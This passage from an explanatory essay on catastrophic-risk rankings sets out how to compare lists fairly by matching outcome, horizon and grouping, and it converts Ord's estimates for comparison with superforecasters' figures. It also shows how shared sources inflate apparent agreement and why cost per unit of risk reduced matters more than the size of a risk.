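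The asteroid chapter fits this explanation too. Its main example is 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres from the impact. That damage would be far below any threshold for a global catastrophe, but the example shows international cooperation working well. Astronomers warned the United Nations once the chance of an impact passed 1%, and later observations lowered the estimate to 0.004%. The foundation may have kept asteroids partly as a model for governing other risks. But it doesn't give its reasons, so it is unclear from the pair how much of the change came from purpose and how much from new opinions about the dangers.

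### How to compare two lists fairly

Most lists do not come in convenient pairs. A fair comparison has to remove as many differences as possible before looking at the ranks:

1. Match the outcome. Extinction estimates belong with extinction estimates, and severity scores with severity scores. If one list uses a broader outcome, note that this will raise its probabilities.
2. Match the horizon, by choosing the same period or converting probabilities to it.
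3. Match the grouping, by merging entries in the more detailed list until it is as broad as the other.
4. Compare the order first, then the size of the estimates.

Merging is possible because the probability of at least one of two events has limits, even when nobody knows how the events are related:

$$\max(p_1, p_2) \leq P(\text{at least one}) \leq p_1 + p_2$$

Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics are 10% and 3.3%, so their combined risk must lie between 10% and 13.3%. On his estimates, an entry as broad as the Council's would therefore be at least 10%, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, even before adding nanotechnology and surveillance. Readers cannot divide the Council's single entry into four, because it contains no information about how much each part contributes. They cannot merge ranks either, because ranks don't show how far apart the entries are.

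Ord and the superforecasters make a good example. He gave a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2120, and they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, which looks like a general disagreement about how dangerous the world is. To match the horizons, suppose that each of Ord's risks stays constant from year to year. A probability over 100 years then becomes, over the tournament's 78 years,

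$$p_{78} = 1 - (1 - p_{100})^{0.78}$$

For the grouping, the superforecasters' separate estimate for engineered pathogens is a better match than their figure for all pathogens.

| Risk | Ord, converted to 78 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.9% | 0.38% | 21 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2.6% | 0.01% | 260 |
| Nuclear war | 0.078% | 0.074% | About 1 |

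Putting the estimates on the same time horizon removes almost all of the disagreement on nuclear war, but most of the disagreement on AI and engineered pandemics remains. The assumption that risk is constant over time is doubtful for AI, because its danger may depend on when developers build much more capable systems. Still, only an extreme assumption about timing would remove a 21-fold difference.

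The outcomes still don't match, because Ord includes disasters that people survive without ever recovering. If this alone explained the gap, about 95% of his AI risk and 99.6% of his pandemic risk would have to come from such disasters. An AI takeover could leave people alive but powerless, so the definition may explain much of the difference on AI. It is a much less plausible explanation for the 260-fold difference on pandemics. The two estimates probably rest on different views of the biology or of how well people would respond, and someone trying to resolve the dispute would do best to start there.

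Sometimes the procedure shows that two lists cannot be compared. AI ranks above biological dangers in the World Economic Forum's ten-year ranking but below them in the United Nations survey. The two surveys differ in outcome, horizon and grouping, and the published ranks are not enough to correct for these differences. The opposite orders are therefore not good evidence that the two panels disagreed.

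### When lists agree

Agreement is also easy to misread. Suppose that a list-maker working alone would include a danger 90% of the time if it deserved a place and 30% of the time if it did not. Each independent inclusion then triples the odds that the danger belongs on the list. Starting from even odds, three independent lists give

$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

or 27 to 1, which is about 96%. If two of the three authors simply copied the other, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. If each of those two had an even chance of copying, the figure is about 86%. A reader who sees three matching lists cannot tell which of these cases applies without knowing how the authors worked.

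*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a study of how institutions govern such risks, states that its hazards came from earlier reports and consultations with colleagues. One of its entries is "unknown risks". Pamlin and Armstrong's team had given this category its own entry in their 2015 list, although only one source in the literature they reviewed had mentioned it. Because the category was so rare, its later appearance probably reflects borrowing from the foundation's reports. More ordinary entries, such as AI and pandemics, may also have been borrowed, but they are too common for their presence to show it.

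Some people also contributed to more than one list. Stauffer and colleagues consulted Shahar Avin, who led the 2018 classification of catastrophic risks that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk co-published Stauffer and colleagues' study. The comparisons have similar connections. Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute funded Sepasspour's report, and Jehn, who thought Sepasspour's eight risks were "spot on", had worked on the horizon scan he reviewed.

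AI has had an advantage in this literature. Jehn and colleagues measured how far different groups of publications cite the same works, and found that the field's founding texts overlapped most with publications on AI and on climate change. They attribute the overlap with AI to the early scholars, many of whom were especially interested in advanced AI and discussed it in those texts. Later researchers often return to the founding texts for definitions, so anyone who starts a new list by reading Bostrom or Ord will come across AI early, whatever later evidence shows.

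The shared entries may still be right. Specialists may read the same works because those works are good, and people who know a subject well should often reach similar conclusions. But a fifth list from the same circle adds much less evidence than a first list from outside it, such as the superforecasters' or the Swiss civil servants'.

Disagreement within the circle can be informative for the same reason. Ord and ÓhÉigeartaigh draw on much of the same literature, but *What could go wrong?* reports that ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks humanity would be very hard to wipe out, because most disasters would leave survivors somewhere. Copying cannot explain why people with the same sources reach different conclusions, so their arguments deserve a closer look.

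### The largest risk and the most useful work

Even a perfect ranking by size would not show where to spend the next dollar. If $p$ is the probability of a catastrophe, $f$ the fraction of that probability a programme would remove and $c$ the programme's cost, then the reduction in risk per dollar is

$$\frac{p \times f}{c}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that danger A has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that spending a billion dollars on it would cut that chance by one hundredth, or 0.05 percentage points. Danger B has a 1% chance, but the same money would cut it by a fifth, or 0.2 points. Spending the money on B would therefore reduce the chance of a catastrophe four times as much, even though B is the smaller risk.

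Suppose there is also a danger C with a 2% chance, and that a billion dollars spent on emergency food and communications would make 5% of catastrophes of each kind survivable. If the three catastrophes cannot happen together, this measure removes 5% of 8%, or 0.4 percentage points, and is better than either specialised programme. Someone ranking the dangers separately could easily miss it. This is the argument for Sepasspour's all-hazards approach, which includes warning systems, disaster response and other measures that work against several catastrophes. The approach has limits, since stored food would not stop an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship.

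Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed an "integrated assessment" that would study all the major risks and the opportunities to reduce them together. Most list-makers cover only the risks. The World Economic Forum also asks respondents which of nine approaches, such as treaties, research or corporate strategies, has the most potential against the risks they rated 6 or 7 for severity over ten years. But it doesn't ask how much an approach would achieve or what it would cost, so the answers can't be combined with the severity scores to set a budget.

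The size of a danger can differ greatly from the usefulness of working on it. The danger from asteroids is small, but engineers know they can change an asteroid's path because in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small one and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. Many list-makers consider the danger from AI large, but they disagree about which measures would reduce it, and $f$ is as uncertain as $p$. Even a danger that ranks low, as nanotechnology now does, can justify a small programme to watch for breakthroughs if $c$ is low enough.
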